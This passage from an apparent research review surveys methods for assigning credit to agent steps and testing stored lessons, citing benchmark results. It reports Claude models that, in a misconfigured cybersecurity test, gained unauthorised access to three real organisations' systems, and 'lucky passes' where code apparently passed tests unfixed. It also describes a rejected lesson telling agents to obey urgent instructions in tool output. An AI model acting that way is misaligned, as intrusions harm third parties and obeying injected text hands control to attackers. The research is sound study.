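The input is a finished trajectory with its outcome, and the output is a score for each step. The program multiplies the ratio by the run's reward to get a value Qₜ, with rewards counting for less the further they are from the step. It then combines this with the GRPO advantage:

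Aₜ = GRPO advantage + ω (Qₜ − mean of Q) / (standard deviation of Q)

ω sets the weight of the hindsight score. In successful runs, the program ignores negative hindsight scores, so no step gets less credit than GRPO would give it. If a failed run has a reward of zero, Qₜ is zero for every step, so the ratio can't help to identify the step that caused the failure.

To estimate h, the program adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and records the probability the model now gives to each action. HCAPO then divides this by the average hindsight probability across the run, rather than by the action's original probability. Tan and colleagues consider the original probability too hard to calculate because an agent could write so many different actions.

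This shortcut can reverse which of two actions gets more credit. Suppose the model, knowing the outcome, gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6. Dividing each by their average, 0.75, gives estimated ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. If the original probabilities were 0.9 and 0.3, the true ratios would be 1 and 2, so the second action should get more credit. An action can therefore get too much credit under this shortcut just because it was predictable.

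HCAPO still trained better agents than GRPO did. With Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The WebShop agent also needed about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. The hindsight calculation took only 8.3% of the training time.

Much of this gain may come from scoring steps separately, whatever the scoring method. GiGPO, which groups steps from different runs that passed through the same state, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. Better training results also don't show that HCAPO's scores identify what caused a success.

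### Resuming from an intermediate state

A *reset* returns the model to an earlier point in an attempt and has it continue from there. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses resets to learn from failed attempts. The model writes several new continuations from a chosen point in a failed attempt, and a verifier is used to give each one a reward. The GRPO formula then converts these rewards into advantages, comparing only continuations with the same beginning. Each advantage applies only to the new text, so the shared beginning gets no credit or blame from this comparison. If one of four continuations succeeds, its advantage is +1.73 and the others each get −0.58.

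This helps when a mistake follows good reasoning. In the earlier bug-fixing example, GRPO penalised a correct diagnosis because the agent later mistyped a variable name. If the program resets the agent to the point after the diagnosis, training can penalise the typo without penalising the diagnosis.

A reset doesn't show which part of a new continuation changed the outcome. To score one step, a developer can compare the success rates of continuations started just before and just after it. If the rate falls from 70% to 30%, the step probably did harm.

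The researchers tested two ways to choose where to resume. RRPO picks a step at random, while SRPO prompts the model to find its first mistake and resumes just before it. In theory, if only one state in ten offers a substantially better choice, identifying those states perfectly would reduce the number of sampled continuations needed for an update by a factor of about 100.

SRPO helped even though real models are imperfect guides. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 maths problems and tested them on ten sets of questions about maths, science and general knowledge. SRPO got the best score on seven sets with the larger model and six with the smaller one. RRPO did about as well as GRPO. In a separate test on programming problems, SRPO matched GRPO's pass rates two to three times faster.

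The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.5 to check where SRPO resumed in the programming attempts. About half the time, it resumed at or before the first mistake Claude identified. In these cases, at least one of four new continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when SRPO resumed too late and kept the mistake. Resuming at a better point helped, but it usually did not rescue the attempt.

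All of these experiments used reasoning and programming problems. The researchers leave tasks in which an agent acts on an environment to future work.

### Guesses and reruns

HCAPO relies on a model's guess about how knowing the outcome would have changed its actions. A reset produces new attempts that a verifier can check. SRPO combines the two. The model guesses where it went wrong, and the new continuations test whether acting differently there helps.

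Scores a model guesses can be good enough to improve training, but they can also reflect the model's mistakes. Zhang therefore recommends checking them against actual reruns before treating them as estimates of what caused an outcome.

Collecting more logs doesn't always solve the problem. Zhang proves that a log can fail to show even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose an agent uses tool A on half of its tasks and tool B on the other half, always succeeds, and chooses between the tools based on something the log doesn't record, such as which server is busy. The log then can't show whether using tool A instead of tool B helped or hurt.

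Tool A might have worked on every task, while tool B would have failed on the tasks where the agent chose A. Always using A would then succeed 50 percentage points more often than always using B. But the log would be the same if B would have worked on every task and A would have failed on the tasks where the agent chose B.

A developer can distinguish these possibilities by restarting from the same state and trying each tool. The developer has to restore everything that could affect the result, including files, databases, web pages and any information the agent has stored. After the step, both sets of runs should use the same model settings, time limit and verifier.

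Repeating the same conversation doesn't always recreate the same conditions. If the agent deleted a file, the file will still be missing after the text is restored. Even if the problem consists only of text, feeding the earlier text back into the model may not reproduce its exact internal state. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical copies several times to measure how much their results differ by chance.

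The number of tokens needed rises quickly as tasks get longer. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents took about 64 turns and used 131,000 tokens per run. Sampling 20 continuations from every turn would require 1,280 more runs. If these averaged half as many tokens as the original run, scoring one trajectory would take about 84 million tokens.

Reruns are also impractical when an action isn't safe to repeat, when a live website changes, or when people may respond differently the second time. A simulator helps only if it reproduces the parts of the environment that matter.

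### Comparing a failure with successful runs

When developers can't rerun a failed task, they can look for steps that differ from those in successful runs. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called OAT, in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. OAT learns from successful trajectories and doesn't need anyone to label the mistakes in failed ones.

For each step, OAT takes a list of numbers that represents the step inside a language model. A small neural network learns how these numbers usually change during a successful run. When the program examines a failed run, it compares each step's representation, hₜ, with the representation it would expect in a successful run, ĥₜ:

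eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

A higher score means a more unusual step. The program can flag the few highest-scoring steps, or every step above a threshold. The threshold might be the score that only 5% of steps exceed in successful runs set aside for this purpose.

OAT was trained on 100 successful trajectories from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It was 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt language models, including GPT-5, to find the faulty steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps it finds, was 20% higher on MCP-Atlas and 7% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark.

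In this test, a step counted as contributing to a failure if it was wrong given what came before, the agent didn't correct it later, and it affected the result. The step counted even if correcting it wouldn't have been enough to rescue the run. Yeh and colleagues chose this definition because several mistakes can jointly cause a failure, and because the people labelling the runs usually can't replay them. The scores therefore measure agreement with people's judgments, not with the results of reruns.

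An unusual step isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent may have found a good approach that none of the successful runs used, and failed for another reason. Conversely, if many of the successful runs used the same bad shortcut, OAT would learn to treat it as normal and might not flag it in a run where it caused a failure.

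## Correct results from unsound reasoning

Estimates of how often agents succeed through unsound reasoning vary widely, partly because researchers look for different faults. Yao and colleagues found invented facts or reasoning behind 6% of ReAct's correct answers, while Ding and colleagues found flawed steps in 20% to 40% of correct maths attempts. Reading every thought takes a lot of work in longer tasks, so researchers have mostly examined what agents did and how they used evidence.

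### Lucky passes in coding

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) ran OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with eight different models on software-fixing tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. On the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, 1,136 runs passed. The researchers classed 122 of these (10.7%) as *lucky passes*, in which the agent used a weak process to reach a fix that passed the tests.

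To score a run, a program labels each action as exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing), verification (running tests or rereading an edited file) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then compares the run with a reference graph, which it builds by merging other passing runs of the same task. Runs share a path where they took equivalent steps and branch where they differed. The score, out of 100, combines six parts.

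| Part of the score | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25% | How much of the closest reference path the run also covered |
| Coherence | 25% | Forward progress, with penalties for going back and for blind retries |
| Stages present | 18% | How many of the reference's kinds of action the run matched at least once |
| Order of stages | 12% | How similar the order of those kinds of action was |
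| Alignment | 10% | How well individual steps matched the reference, partly taking order into account |
| Outcome | 10% | Full marks for a pass, none for a failure |

The formula for coherence is

coherence = F / (F + B) × (1 − r / T)

F is the number of moves forward, such as from exploring to editing, and B is the number of moves back, such as from testing to exploring. T is the total number of moves, and r is the number of blind retries. A run of 12 moves, with six forward, two back and four blind retries, has a coherence of 0.5.

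Passing runs that scored 70 or more counted as ideal (229 runs), those from 47 to 70 as solid (785), and those below 47 as lucky. The lower cutoff comes from a pilot study, in which a score of about 46 on a similar scale best separated passing runs from failing ones, so lucky passes scored roughly as typical failing runs do.

The share of passes that were lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Newer or more successful models didn't always have a lower share. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, the third-highest rate, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

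The program also sorted the lucky passes into five categories.

| Category | Runs | Runs with no verification | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | 17 | Kept retrying or going in circles until something passed |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | 18 | Seemed to fix only part of the problem |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 19 | Made a fix within eight steps and never checked it |
| Different but valid | 15 | 2 | Solved the problem in a way the reference didn't contain |
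| Excessive exploration | 5 | 1 | Searched for a very long time without focus |

### An untidy process can still be sound

Some of these runs look wasteful but not unsound. In one, GPT-4.1 had to make a one-line fix to the web framework Django. It found the right file, made the fix and ran the relevant tests, which passed at step 43. It then spent 57 more steps listing and reading directories. The run used 2.6 million tokens and counted as a lucky pass, but the extra steps don't make the reasoning behind the fix any worse.

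In another run, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it, and checked the fix. The run scored only 37 because it had little in common with the reference. Sahoo and colleagues accept that scores like this partly reflect gaps in the reference. Without the "different but valid" category, the lucky rate falls to 9.4%.

Returning to an earlier step can be a sign of good reasoning. An agent that runs a test, learns that its fix was wrong and goes back to reading the code is responding to evidence, but it still loses coherence points. Repeated loops of this kind were more common among ideal passes (47.6%) than lucky ones (18.0%). Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but when they occurred, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps in lucky passes and 2.7 in ideal ones.

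The "incomplete fix" label also needs some caution, because the program assigns it mainly when a run has little in common with other successful runs, and nobody checked by hand that all 41 fixes were incomplete. Two passing runs on one task, a bug in the Python library Requests, appear to have made no change to the library. One agent only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and the other spent 34 steps reading and searching. Unless an edit is missing from the logs, unfixed code must have passed the tests, which would make these runs false positives rather than correct results from weak reasoning.

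Because the references come from successful runs, a shortcut that many agents share can look normal, as it can in OAT. On 30 of the 47 tasks, the runs available for the reference included at least one lucky pass. When the researchers rebuilt the references without lucky passes, the lucky rate rose from 8.3% to 9.2%. (Their starting figure was lower than 10.7% because they had chosen the reference runs differently.)

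The score also doesn't account for the agent's written thoughts. An agent can work methodically from a false diagnosis, or diagnose a bug correctly and then make a quick fix without testing it. The 10.7% is therefore an estimate of how often coding agents succeed through a process that looks weak, and the rate of unsound reasoning could be higher or lower.

### Agents that don't use their evidence

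*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined the reasoning more directly, using more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

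The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and mark how the steps depended on each other. This let them search for patterns, such as a result that no later step used. On 25 runs that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people's labels matched each other.

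In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis it never tried to test. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26% of runs, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

These figures cover failed runs as well as successful ones, so they don't show what share of successes were unsound. The 26% is a share of all the sampled runs, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three out of every four refutations.

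Agents left evidence unused in 82% of runs on the procedural tasks and 60% of runs on the tasks that required hypotheses. But they were much more successful on the procedural tasks, where the best agents solved nearly all of the easier versions. Perhaps ignoring much of the evidence there did no harm, such as when it was a message confirming that a file had been saved. An agent may also be able to follow a standard procedure to the right result without understanding the evidence along the way. Either way, success on a procedural task is poor evidence that an agent can test hypotheses.

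On the harder tasks, working out the structure of a molecule and identifying ions, agents had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts. Ríos-García and colleagues connect this unreliability to the agents' reasoning, but an agent that succeeds half the time, for whatever reason, has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The result shows that one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, but it doesn't show that the reasoning behind the successes was unsound.

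Giving an agent just one or two steps of an earlier successful run helped on some procedural tasks. For identifying ions and molecules, and for planning how to synthesise a chemical, it helped only when the agent received almost the whole run. The program around the model mattered little. In a statistical model of the agents' results, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the choice between two common ways of running the agent accounted for 1.5%. All three models tested are now old, and newer ones may use evidence better, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

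### Correct answers without visible support

An agent that answers questions by searching the web is easier to trace, because each part of its answer should come from something it found. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 1,350 search runs by five agents into graphs. Each search is a point, and an arrow shows where its result contributed to a later search or to the final answer. If part of the answer has no visible source in the run, the arrow comes from a point labelled "prior knowledge".

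The researchers scored each run on how well its evidence was organised, whether the searches behind the answer covered the question's requirements, and how much the answer relied on prior knowledge. Well-organised evidence forms a chain if each clue depends on the one before, but mostly leads directly to the answer if the agent can check the clues separately.

Runs with higher scores were more often correct. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with chains of clues, agents answered correctly in 55.6% of the runs in the top third by score and 8.4% of those in the bottom third. Correct answers therefore usually, but not always, had visible support.

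Sang and colleagues then examined 100 runs in which the score did not match whether the answer was correct. In 32 of them, the answer was correct but the score was low. Most of these agents had searched too much, for example by repeating nearly identical queries, so their evidence was scattered. A smaller group had relied on unverified prior knowledge that happened to be right. Only this smaller group seems to have reached correct answers through unsound reasoning, and even these agents may have had good reason to trust what they remembered.

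The other 68 runs had high scores and wrong answers. In one, the agent connected a question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars without evidence and kept collecting facts about him, even though some of its findings contradicted the question. The run scored high because the searches formed an orderly path to its answer. A program that rewarded orderly evidence could therefore reward an agent for organizing evidence around a bad guess.

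The graphs also contain errors, because a language model decided which results had contributed to which searches. Their average F1 score, measured against 100 graphs that people had labelled, was 86% for all arrows and 76% for those from prior knowledge. The graphs show only what appears in the log, so if an agent used a search result without mentioning it, the answer may look unsupported even though the result supported it.

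### How unsound successes spread through memory

An agent can store a bad reason as a lesson because it accompanied success. For example, an agent might notice that its runs tend to succeed when it visits the fridge first. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the two in a sample of ALFWorld runs. But agents tend to visit the fridge early when they have to cool something, and they also tend to succeed at those tasks. The correlation fell to 0.03 after the researchers controlled for the type of task. A lesson to visit the fridge first would be useless for tasks such as heating an egg, even though many successful runs would seem to support it.

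Here the agent could in principle discover the mistake, because its memory records the type of task. The problem is harder if the memory doesn't record the common cause. For example, a well-designed agent might explore rooms in a spiral and also succeed often for other reasons. If the memory doesn't record how good the agent was, the spiral will seem to explain the success.

A third kind of false pattern comes from choosing which runs to keep in memory. Suppose a run succeeds if the agent either uses a good method or starts in an easy position. Each advantage is present in half of all runs, independently of the other, so 75 out of 100 runs succeed. Among the successes, all 25 runs from hard positions used the good method, but only 25 of the 50 from easy positions did. In a memory that keeps only successes, the starting position would appear linked to the method, although it isn't. The memory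 would also contain 25 successes for the bad method and none of its 25 failures.

To measure how such patterns affect agents, the researchers planted them in memory records and asked questions that were likely to make an agent rely on them. The table shows results on ALFWorld for the model Qwen3.6-27B with each of four memory systems. The last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning relied on a false pattern.

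| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Choice of which runs to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system made the agent more successful on ordinary tasks but also more likely to follow false patterns. The most accurate system, AriGraph, was also the most easily misled. The researchers explain that a system good at finding relevant records also finds misleading ones, because it uses the same kind of matching for both.

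The size of the increase depends on how they built the test. They planted the patterns only in the memory, so an agent without a memory had much less to mislead it. The patterns also didn't come from the agents' own successes, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents pick up such patterns in normal use. Agents do sometimes pick them up, as Ye and colleagues' agent did with its formula for straight-line distance.

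The paper proposes a correction called CAMEL, which removes what records from the same step have in common and prioritizes records whose relevance doesn't depend on shared context. With AriGraph and a Llama 4 model, it raised accuracy on ALFWorld from 71.6% to 83.2% and reduced reliance on patterns with an unrecorded cause from 61.8% to 42.5%. CAMEL also decides whether to store a record by how much it differs from existing ones, regardless of whether the run succeeded. Filtering by success helped the agent in Cao and colleagues' experiments, however, so a developer may have to choose between a store with fewer bad examples and one with a less biased record of what works.

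### A false belief and an effective action

An action can succeed even when the agent is badly wrong about its situation. In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models received instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Any model that believed its instructions was wrong about where it was, but its intrusion still succeeded.

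The same intrusions would probably have worked in a realistic simulation. By Bayes' rule, a success is no evidence for a belief if it was equally likely whether the belief was true or false. A simple rule that validates reasoning by successful actions would still increase trust in the belief for any model that held it, because the model's actions had the intended effect. Whether the models should have acted at all depended heavily on whether the belief was true, which the success of the intrusions couldn't show.

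### When success does establish soundness

Most verifiers check a result. Suppose an agent has to say whether the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*². It works out the first five sums, gets 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and answers yes. The answer is correct, so a verifier with an answer key will accept it.

But five examples don't prove the general claim. The same kind of reasoning would suggest that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, because it is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. When *n* is 40, the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

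A *proof checker* such as Lean checks the argument. The agent writes both the claim and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Lean would reject a proof that stopped after five examples. It would accept one showing that the claim holds for *n* = 1, and that if it holds for any *n*, it also holds for the next number, because

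*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

AI systems have used proof checkers for much harder problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing proofs in Lean. People first translated the problems into Lean. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof took up to three days to solve a problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the solutions under the contest's rules.

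Lean checks the finished proof, not the search that led to it. The system may have followed false leads, or tried a step for a bad reason and kept it because it worked. The proof is still valid because every step in it passed the check. But flaws in the search would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the system's next unproved guess.

Acceptance by a proof checker is strong evidence because a bad argument almost never passes. Suppose only one submitted proof in 100 is valid, and the checker accepts 90% of valid proofs and one in 10,000 invalid ones. With these invented figures, a single acceptance raises the probability that the proof is valid from 1% to about 99%. In the earlier example of an ordinary success, the probability of soundness rose only from 50% to 64%.

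People still have to check that the formal claim means what they intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, the agent may give a valid proof of a different, easier claim. They also have to check which axioms the proof uses, because an agent that could add any axiom could prove anything.

Most of an agent's reasoning doesn't prove its conclusions. An agent has good reason to look for soap in the bathroom because soap is likely to be there, but it may not find any. Formal checking can help with part of such reasoning. If an agent has to book the cheapest flight, a program can confirm that its choice follows from the listed prices, but the agent has to check the website to find out whether those prices include baggage fees.

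## Tests that make success better evidence

The agent that books flights by listed price will succeed on any route where airlines charge nothing for baggage, but so would an agent that added baggage fees to the price. The two agents would choose differently on a route where baggage fees make the flight with the lowest listed price more expensive than another flight, and a verifier that counted the fees would accept only the second agent's booking.

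The philosopher Mayo (2025) makes this a general requirement in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, where data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a *severe* test, one that would probably have exposed it if it were false. In *Severe Testing* (2019), Mayo adds that a well-tested claim isn't the same as a probable one. For example, a lesson to check the date before booking is probably good advice, but it remains untested if nobody has tried it where it could fail.

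In a Bayesian calculation, too, success on a more severe test is stronger evidence of soundness. Suppose a strategy has a 50% chance of being sound, and a test is passed by 90% of sound strategies and 50% of unsound ones. One success then raises the probability of soundness to 64%. With a harder test that sound strategies pass just as often but only 5% of unsound ones pass, one success raises it to 95%.

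Many agent memory systems use no such test. RefRea validates a lesson after any reward, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from a run without trying them out.

### Trying to break a lesson before keeping it

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) first let an agent write lessons straight into its memory. Many of the lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did the most harm, and adding a condition often fixed them.

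Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), treats each new lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. In one of their examples, a lesson about booking round-trip flights, the scope is any round-trip request that gives the route and both dates. The behaviour change is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search that contains both dates, and the verifier is a program that checks the booking database.

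After a run, a language model proposes up to three lessons in this form. For each one, the program collects three sets of test cases:

- 8 *target cases*, where the lesson should help. They fall within its scope but differ on the surface from the task it came from.
- 16 *overreach cases*, which try to make the lesson misfire. Some lie at the edge of its scope or just outside it, some are decoys that look like target cases but need different behaviour, and some are similar tasks that the agent already solves.
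- 16 *solved cases* from the agent's archive, which the lesson mustn't spoil.

The cases come from old tasks, altered versions of the original task, and a language model. The program discards any case that the verifier can't score reliably.

The agent then attempts the cases with and without the lesson, which stays out of permanent memory for now. If Δ(x) is the score on case x with the lesson minus the score without it, the program calculates

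G = average of Δ(x) over the target cases

P = share of overreach cases where the score fell or the expected effect didn't occur

D = average loss of score over the solved cases, counting improvements as zero

It keeps the lesson only if

G ≥ 0.03 and P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01

These limits are stricter than they look. One failure in 16 overreach cases is 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all of them.

If a lesson helps on the target cases but fails elsewhere, the program tries once to narrow the lesson's scope to exclude the failures. It then tests the narrower lesson on a new set of cases. If no simple condition separates the failures from the safe cases, it rejects the lesson.

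Take the lesson to search folders with a recursive function, which works until the folders are nested too deeply. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Scope: any folder | Scope: folders under 500 levels deep |
|---|---|---|
| Target cases solved, without and with the lesson | 4 and 6 of 8 (G = 0.25) | 4 and 5 of 8 (G = 0.125) |
| Overreach cases failed | 4 of 16 (P = 0.25) | 0 of 16 (P = 0) |
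| Solved cases spoiled | 1 of 16 (D = 0.0625) | 0 of 16 (D = 0) |
| Decision | Narrow the scope | Keep |

A rule that looked only at the target cases would have preferred the first version.

Something similar happened with a real lesson about calendars, which advised editing the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised scores on the target cases by 10.4 percentage points, but failed 3 of 16 overreach cases because it also applied when the user wanted a second event or only a new reminder. The program then narrowed the lesson to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matched. The gain fell to 7.6 points, and the overreach failures disappeared.

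The program rejected altogether another lesson, that the agent should obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. Following this lesson sped up some tasks, but it would also let anyone who could write to that tool take control of the agent, and narrowing the lesson's scope could not separate the helpful cases from the harmful ones.

The program keeps testing a lesson after accepting it. Each time the agent uses the lesson, the program checks for the expected effect and updates a running score of violations. If the score gets too high, the agent stops retrieving the lesson.

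### What the extra cases achieved

With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE completed 39.8% of WebArena's web tasks and 78.8% of AppWorld's app tasks. ACE, a method that keeps revising a playbook of advice, completed 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. The strongest competitor on WebArena used GPT-4o and completed 36.7% of the tasks, while FGSE completed 39.2% with that model.

The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time. A lesson counts as harmful here if it passed the tests but lowered scores on tasks outside those tests.

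| Version | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful share of kept lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No target cases | 36.8% | 74.9% | 8.2% |
| No overreach cases | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No solved cases | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing of scope | 37.1% | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| Language model judges the results | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |

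The overreach cases cut the share of harmful lessons by about two thirds, but raised the WebArena score by only 2.4 points. Perhaps overbroad lessons do damage on few of the benchmark's tasks. The reduction in harmful lessons could matter more to someone whose agent makes purchases or deletes files.

In one run, the program kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the target test, and these failed 22.8% of their overreach cases on average. The kept lessons failed 1.28% on average. With 16 cases per lesson and a 5% limit, a kept lesson could not have failed even one case, so that run probably used different settings.

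With about eight cases per lesson, the program also detected roughly twice as many bad lessons using cases chosen to suit each lesson as it did using randomly chosen cases.

### What the guarantee assumes

Tang and colleagues prove that a lesson which passes will, with high probability, also meet the three limits on untried cases. But the theorem covers a stricter rule than the one used in their experiments. The stricter rule replaces the measured values of G, P and D with cautious estimates that allow for bad luck in the choice of cases.

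That makes a large difference with so few cases. A lesson that fails one overreach case in ten would pass all 16 about 19% of the time. The theorem guarantees a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence only if the lesson passes more than 150 overreach cases without a failure. With only eight target cases, no lesson could satisfy the stricter rule, because the allowance for chance would exceed the greatest possible gain.

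The theorem also requires fresh cases for the final test. If the program narrowed a lesson's scope to avoid four failures and then tested the lesson on the same four cases, success would mean very little. The final cases must be random draws from some population. FGSE instead picks the cases with the highest risk scores, which makes the test harder but doesn't fit the theorem well.

Above all, the guarantee covers only the kinds of cases the program generates. If the agent's real cases differ from the generated ones, the failure rate can be higher by as much as the two populations differ. In the folder example, if the program had generated no deeply nested folders, it would have kept the lesson for every folder.

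### Having other models review the lesson

FGSE reruns the agent to find out what a lesson does. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses other models to read the evidence. It addresses lessons in which an agent endorses its own mistake.

Their example is an airline that doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for booking changes. An agent tries to pay with one and the system refuses. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The failure was real, but the advice still recommends the forbidden payment. The researchers call this the *self-confirmation trap*. The term wouldn't cover a lesson that accurately recorded the refusal and warned against certificates.

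Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), has three stages:

1. **Execute.** Two agents built on different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distill.** A third model compares the four trajectories with the rules and the feedback from the environment, and proposes one to three lessons with conditions for using them.
3. **Verify.** The two models that ran the task separately review each lesson, and the program stores it only if both approve.

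In the certificate example, another agent might have paid with a gift card, and comparing the two attempts would suggest that the payment method was the problem. The reviewers don't run the task again, so they can only catch errors that are visible from the four trajectories or the rules.

Three people counted the traps by reading stored lessons from online-shop tasks in which at least one run had failed. They didn't know which method had produced each lesson. The table also gives average success rates on customer-service tasks that the agents hadn't seen while building their memories.

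| Method | Lessons that endorsed an error | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% |
| Agent reflects on its own run | 22.0% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 16.0% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four runs | 11.0% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 5.0% | 85.1% |

The researchers don't report how many lessons the readers checked, so it is unclear how precise the trap rates are.

In another test, the reviewers voted on a pool of proposed lessons, 80% of which people had judged correct. After both reviewers had voted, 96.5% of the remaining lessons were correct, but the votes had also removed 18% of the correct lessons in the pool.

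The second reviewer seems to have added information. One reviewer rejected 60% of the wrong lessons and the other rejected 68%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would reject 87.2% of the wrong lessons, and the actual figure was 88%. Such independence isn't guaranteed, since the judges that Asadolahi and colleagues averaged shared many of their mistakes. It may have helped that EDV's reviewers had four trajectories and a written set of rules to check against.

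Wrong lessons affect what agents do. The researchers picked cases where an agent would retrieve a lesson containing a trap, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and succeeded in 40%. With the lesson removed, it repeated the error in 30% and succeeded in 55%. With the lesson corrected, it repeated the error in 20% and succeeded in 65%.

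The reviews' effect on overall results is less clear. On shop tasks that the agents had already encountered, EDV completed 88.6% with the reviews and 87.1% without them. With a single model in every role, it completed 86.6% to 87.1%, depending on the model.

The reviewers can still share a misconception, and each partly judges its own runs. A tool's response can also mislead them. If the airline's system had accepted the certificate by mistake, both agents might have stored the payment as good practice, although the rules forbade it.

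### Letting the agent look up where a lesson came from

A lesson that passes review can still mislead an agent later. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without a memory but failed with one. They collected 355 such failures from five memory methods, including their own. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for the cause at the point where they diverged.

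| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was sound but didn't apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 |
| No link to a lesson | 171 |

The model labeled 184 of the failures (52%) as cases where following a lesson had caused problems for the agent. It based these labels largely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal why the agent acted.

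One of the wrong lessons came from ExpeL, the early system that let GPT-4 vote on lessons. The lesson was that ALFWorld tasks that require examining an object under a lamp are complete once the object is beside the lit lamp. An agent that followed it placed a vase there and stopped too early, because the game requires the agent to hold the object. One of the runs behind the lesson showed this requirement, since a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several steps and the game ended only when the agent picked it up.

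Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, lets the agent find evidence like this. For each past run, a language model writes a summary of why the run succeeded or failed and up to three short lessons. Each lesson links to the summary and to the full trajectory. The agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its prompt. It is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or came from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails.

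Across eight sets of tasks, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 79.5 points out of 100 without a memory. It averaged 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The best of the three older memory methods, ReasoningBank, averaged 81.7.

The links also reduced failures on tasks that the agent could solve without a memory, defined as those where it had succeeded in at least two of three runs. The agent failed 6.5% of these tasks with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace.

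Some of those failures would have happened anyway. When the researchers ran the agent again without a memory, it failed 9.7% of the same tasks. WikiTrace's memory therefore prevented more failures than it caused. The 355 failures should also be interpreted with caution, since three successes in a row don't prove that an agent would have succeeded a fourth time.

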